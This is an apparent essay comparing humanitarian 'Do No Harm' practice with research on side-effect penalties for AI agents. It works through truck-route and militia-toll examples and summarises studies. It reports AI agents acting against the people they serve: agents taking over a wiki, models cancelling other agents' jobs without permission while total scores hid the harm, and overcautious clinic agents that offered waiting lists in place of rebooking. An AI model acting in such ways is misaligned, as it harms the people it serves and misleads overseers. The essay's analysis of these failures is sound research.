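The real rate is hard to know, partly because outsiders depend on companies to report what their agents do. Fortune (2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki earlier in the year, and OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October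 that the company had introduced new measures to prevent another breach like the one in June. Australians will struggle to judge those measures unless OpenAI also tells them promptly when one fails.

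## Where aid practice and side-effect penalties differ

Relief agencies that trace a programme's effects on a conflict are trying to prevent the same kind of damage as designers who penalise AI agents for side effects. Aid practice is generally better at working out what could go wrong, because it starts with the people in a place and what they want. Side-effect research is better at comparing harms once someone has identified them, and it has better evidence about what happens when many agents operate in the same place.

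### When stopping is the harmful choice

Suppose an AI agent sends cash to 2,000 families every month. The stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step, which here means a month in which no money goes out. The agent can therefore skip the payment without any penalty, but it could be penalized for sending the money because that changes a great deal. Yet families who expected the money may already have bought food on credit. After USAID closed, violence rose in places that had relied on its money, so designers can't assume that stopping is safe.

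They could make "keep paying" the baseline instead. That would protect the families, but if a militia later took over the recipient list, the agent could keep paying the militia's friends without penalty. Somebody has to check periodically whether the baseline is still good.

Doing nothing is also a poor baseline when the existing situation is unjust. In Rwanda before the genocide, an agent penalized for disturbing its surroundings would have had a reason to leave the ethnic quotas and identity cards in place.

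Whether an AI assistant counts as having harmed a bystander can depend on what the assistant is compared with. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes a small experiment in which simulated assistants were trained to help one user in a grid that the user shared with a bystander. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved the box at any time, but it learned to leave it there because the user never needed to go to that corner. Compared with an assistant that did nothing, it had done no harm. Yang and colleagues compared it with an assistant that acted at random and might free the bystander by accident, and by that standard the bystander was worse off.

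Penalties can also discourage good side effects. Lindner and colleagues point out that if an agent found a free way to capture carbon dioxide while doing its job, it should use it, but an impact penalty would discourage it from doing so. In conflict-sensitive aid work, staff are supposed to look for chances to do this kind of good, such as by strengthening a committee that already settles disputes over wells.

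Aid practice handles baselines better than side-effect penalties do, because it starts from the view that withholding help also has effects. However, it doesn't tell staff which comparison to make.

### The toll that nobody had counted

In the earlier truck example, route A crossed a weak bridge that the truck would damage, and route B was a longer road. With λ at 0.5, route B scored higher, with 8.5 points to route A's 7.

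Suppose a militia runs a checkpoint on route B and takes $400 from each truck. The penalty depends only on whether the truck can still reach a clinic, a school and a market. Paying the toll doesn't change that, so route B still scores 8.5. The militia might eventually use the money to close the road, but this would affect the score only if the agent predicted it.

If a driver mentions the toll, the designers can add a penalty for it, say half a point for every $100 the militia earns. Route B's score then drops to 6.5, so the truck takes route A instead and damages the bridge. The agency would probably prefer a third option, such as sending the food over the bridge in smaller trucks.

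| Route | Task reward | Penalty for lost access | Score without the toll | Penalty for the toll | Score with the toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: heavy truck over the bridge | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| B: heavy truck on the long road | 9 | 0.5 | **8.5** | 2 | 6.5 |
| C: small trucks over the bridge | 8 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 0 | **7.5** |

The formula can easily compare the toll and the third route once both are in the table, but it would not have led the designers to the toll. Staff using Do No Harm would have a good chance of finding it, because the framework has them ask who gains from each detail of a delivery.

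The agency could also strengthen the bridge. If it could then carry a heavy truck safely, route A would score 10. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) studies this kind of solution, in which people make small changes to an agent's surroundings so that its side effects do less damage. But in a war, a stronger bridge can also carry heavier military vehicles, so the agency would need to analyse the effects of strengthening it too.

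Yang and colleagues tried to measure effects on bystanders directly, using a quantity called empowerment, which is roughly how much a person's own choices affect where they end up. They tested two kinds of assistant, one that tried to increase the user's empowerment and one that guessed the user's goal and helped with it. The bystander lost empowerment in 27 to 96% of randomly generated layouts, depending on the assistant's aim and abilities.

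The highest and lowest rates of harm both came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps. The goal-guessing assistant did harm in 96% of layouts, probably because it treated the bystander's movements as interference, while the other did harm in 27%. The ability to do harm therefore mattered less than what the designers had asked for, which is encouraging because designers can change that.

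But measuring empowerment would not detect the toll either, because the villagers along route B could still go wherever they went before, at least until the militia spent the money.

### Militias can change their behaviour

Side-effect penalties generally treat an agent's surroundings as something it might break. In a conflict, the surroundings include people who respond to what an aid agency does, and some of them are trying to profit from it.

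In the example, the militia loses its income when the trucks start using the bridge, but it could lower its toll. At $200, route B scores 7.5, the same as the small trucks, so a militia that had worked out the formula could charge $190 and the trucks would come back. The agency would in effect have revealed the highest toll it was willing to pay. A firm rule against paying would avoid this, but the agency would sometimes have to leave food undelivered.

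The militia could instead move its checkpoint to the bridge. The trucks would then return to the long road, and the militia would follow them. If the militia has only one checkpoint, the agency could toss a coin before each trip to choose between routes B and C. The militia would then catch about half the trucks wherever it put the checkpoint, and the average score would be 7. The agency gets only 6.5 if the militia is always waiting on the long road. However, with the coin toss, drivers would not know their route until the last minute.

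An ordinary side-effect penalty would not lead to this solution, because it does not model the militia's response. The bystanders in Yang and colleagues' study did not learn either, and kept trying the path they had planned to their goal even if the assistant blocked them every time. The researchers made this simplification deliberately and acknowledge that real people might adapt.

Aid workers are well ahead of work on side-effect penalties in anticipating how others will react. They have seen militias tax convoys and insurgents attack a programme before it paid out any money. But they seldom estimate in advance how much harm such a reaction would do, and simple calculations like these could help.

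### Who decides what counts as harm

The main side-effect penalties measure what the agent itself could still do. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, instead reward an agent partly for how well others will be able to do after it has finished. In simplified form:

*total reward = a × the agent's own reward + b × the future reward that others can expect*

They call *a* and *b* caring coefficients. In one test, two simulated workers each had to make a box in a factory that had only one key. With *a* set to 1 and *b* to 0, the first worker left with the key and scored −24, while the second could not get in and scored −123. Returning the key would have lowered the first worker's score by one point and raised the second's by 90.

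The first worker therefore returned the key whenever *b* was above 1/90, so even an agent that gave very little weight to others could avoid most of the harm. When *b* was above 1, the first worker let the other worker use the key first. It lost eight points by doing so and saved the other worker eight.

But giving one person's interests a lot of weight can hurt someone else. In another test, the agent weighted a garden owner's interests ten times as heavily as its own. It gave up 50 points to build a fence around the flowers, which forced a third agent to take a longer route.

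The designers also have to choose how to combine other people's interests. In another example, the agent must leave a doll for the next agent to play with. If it maximises the average benefit, it puts the doll near most of the others. If it considers only the worst case, it reduces the distance for whoever is farthest away. If it counts only losses, it leaves the doll where it is, because moving it would make one of the others worse off. An agency choosing a place to hand out food has the same three options, and it cannot tell from the mathematics which is fairest.

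*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) suggests giving more weight to worse-off groups, or using a voting rule to combine the wishes of people within a group. Both are sensible if the agent knows what people want. The earlier paper acknowledges that it does not address how to get realistic information about this, and that people's gains and losses may be on very different scales.

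The obvious way to learn which side effects people mind is to ask them. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) reviews agents that learn this from feedback. One example is a self-driving car that splashes pedestrians when it speeds through puddles. According to the paper, the right balance between speed and splashing depends on how much the user will tolerate, but the user is inside the car and doesn't get wet. Aid agencies make a similar mistake when they survey only their recipients.

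Asking questions also takes people's time. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, developed a way for a robot to ask fewer and better questions. The robot groups similar situations and asks more about the groups where earlier answers showed it was wrong. It also chooses whether to ask people to approve an action, correct it or pick the safer of two, which take different amounts of effort. In simulations, the robot learned to avoid side effects this way.

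The method assumes immediate and accurate feedback, which is rare where people are afraid. If displaced people are less likely than residents to complain, an agent that learns from complaints could conclude that it harmed residents more even when it harmed displaced people more.

Aid practice has the better principle, that the people affected should judge the harm, but agencies often fail to apply it. Some Rohingya refugees, for example, never knowingly agreed to share their data. The technical work is more useful at the next stage, when an agency has heard what people want and has to turn it into a decision.

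### Harmless alone, harmful together

Several programmes can do damage together even if each is harmless by itself. Suppose a well can serve 30 people an hour and 20 residents an hour already use it. Three agencies each launch an assistant that sends eight more people an hour. One assistant alone would bring the total to 28, so an agency testing only its own assistant would see no queue. With all three running, 44 people arrive and the queue grows by 14 each hour.

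It isn't obvious how to divide the blame among the three agencies. If any one of them stopped, the queue would grow by six an hour instead of 14, so each seems responsible for eight. Those shares add up to 24, which is more than the total growth of 14.

*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes a system for robots in this position. A central monitor measures the harm they do together and works out how much each robot could have reduced it by changing its own behaviour. It then scales these amounts so they add up to the total harm. Each of the three agencies would get a third of the blame, or just under five people an hour.

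Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested the blame system with two small robots making deliveries in a room where some harm was unavoidable. Robots that ignored side effects caused them in about 40% of the situations they passed through, compared with 10% for robots that used the blame system. The "considerate" method, adapted for several robots, did no better than ignoring side effects. Rustagi and Saisubramanian think each robot did less to avoid side effects because it received a smaller penalty.

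AI agents built on language models have trouble sharing too. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving several people with a team in which each person had their own agent, across 77 scenarios in four settings and with up to five models. On average, the teams did worse in every setting.

One setting was a fully booked clinic. To fit in an urgent patient in time, an agent had to move somebody's routine appointment and then find that person a new one. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol did both for 93% of patients as a single coordinator but 57% as a team. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5's rate fell from 85% to 70%.

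In another setting, agents shared a limited computing budget. A team of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a single coordinator achieved 64%. Larger teams also had more agents that did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

OpenAI's models and the Chinese model Qwen often stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without permission, about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall, so the total score hid the harm to the people whose jobs the agents cancelled, much as a district average can hide what happened to one group.

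Letting the agents talk was not enough. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better with only the calendar and shared notes than when they could also message each other. In a third setting, where agents placed group orders, the agent placing the order almost always received the relevant request, but often too late to take it into account. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages made 73% of Opus 5's failed runs succeed, while rerunning them unchanged made 46% succeed.

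Agents that think alike can also interfere with each other's work. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that had eight jobs to complete and saw the same record. Groups using Google's Gemini completed about five jobs on average. When the researchers gave each agent a different number, the average rose to 7.25. Giving all nine the same number did not produce this gain, and another model, Haiku, did not improve in either case. Relief agencies that read the same map of needs may likewise all send trucks to the same district, and a rota could help them spread out.

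AI research deals with joint effects better than aid practice does, because researchers can run the same situation with and without a coordinator. Aid agencies hold coordination meetings, but a Do No Harm analysis usually covers only one programme. If each of the three agencies in the example published how many people its assistant sends to each well, they could reveal the problem.

Aid agencies should be more careful about adopting a single coordinator for everything. The coordinator in the experiments saw every user's request. In a war, whoever ran such a system would hold a list of people's requests that armed groups and governments would want, and would have great power over who gets help.

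### What aid agencies could borrow

Agencies could start by writing down their baseline. "The programme reduced tension" might mean less tension than last year, than in similar districts, or than there would have been if another agency had run it. These comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions, and staff who haven't agreed on one may argue without noticing that they are answering different questions.

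They could also state how much they would give up to avoid harm. Saisubramanian and her colleagues describe a method in which designers set a "slack", the most task performance an agent may sacrifice to reduce side effects. In the truck example, a slack of one point allows routes A and B, and the agent would choose B because its penalties total 2.5, compared with 3 for A. A slack of two points also allows the small trucks, which do the least harm. A manager could similarly tell staff that they may accept a delivery up to 20% worse if it keeps money from the militia.

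Stating the trade-off also exposes inconsistent decisions. If one office pays a $400 toll to feed 500 people and another refuses a $300 toll to feed the same number, at least one of them is probably making a mistake, unless the two militias are very different. An agency should keep its exact limits private, since a militia could use them to set its tolls.

Aid agencies could easily copy the idea of asking more questions where earlier answers were surprising. An agency planning 200 interviews could spread the first 100 evenly across different kinds of places, then do most of the rest where people had contradicted its analysis. It should keep a few for the other places, in case conditions there change.

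Agencies could also test whether they are being too cautious. AI researchers routinely test their agents for this, because a strong enough penalty on side effects makes an agent do nothing, and the failure is obvious. When an agency turns down too many good projects, the failure goes unnoticed because nobody counts the people it might have helped.

Sonnet 5's agents seem to have been too cautious in the clinic experiment. When they failed to get an urgent patient seen in time, they had often offered a waiting list, self-care advice or the emergency department instead of moving a routine appointment. After the researchers told the agents to book such patients the same day and act on what they heard, the team's success rate rose from 65% to 92%, above the coordinator's 74%.

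An agency could run a similar test by writing up 20 past projects that clearly should have gone ahead and 20 that clearly should not have. Staff who don't know the outcomes would then apply the agency's rules to all 40. If they reject 18 of the bad projects but also 12 of the good ones, either the rules are too strict or staff are reading them too strictly.

### Can a penalty represent social harm?

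An aid worker might object that social harm cannot be reduced to a numerical penalty. There is no obvious way to weigh a family's humiliation in a food queue against a faster delivery. Once an agency has a number, its managers may also stop looking for harms that the number leaves out.

Theory partly supports this objection. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse an agent whose score includes only some of the things people care about, in a world with limited resources. In one example, a website's owners value advertising income, good conversations, variety and community well-being. Software that maximises only the first two makes things better at first, then worse as it diverts attention from the others.

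In the example, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. An even split gives each a value of 5, for a total of 20. If the software puts everything into the two it measures and the others fall to zero, those two reach about 7 each, for a total of only about 14. If the neglected values can fall far below zero, people can end up much worse off than when they started.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show that, under their assumptions, an extremely capable agent pursuing a fixed goal defined by outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, and that designers would need to provide an impractical amount of information to make the goal safe. The danger comes from the agent's competence, since an agent that acts at random is unlikely to cause serious harm.

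These are good reasons not to give a powerful agent a formula and leave it alone, but weaker reasons against more limited use of a penalty. Marklund and his colleagues also show that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that people can benefit if they keep revising the goal as conditions change. An agency could do this by reviewing its penalties each month with the people who live along the road.

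A rough number is often enough, too. In the truck example, the small trucks become the best choice once the penalty for each $100 of militia income exceeds a quarter of a point. Staff only have to decide whether avoiding the harm from $400 is worth a somewhat worse delivery, without knowing exactly how large that harm is. They have to make that decision anyway, because they have to choose a road.

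An agency should forbid some actions outright, however, because a large enough reward can outweigh any penalty. An agent that is only penalized for handing an army a list of names might still do so to secure a valuable enough delivery. The agency should keep penalties for harms it is prepared to trade against each other, such as delays, extra fuel and wear on a bridge.
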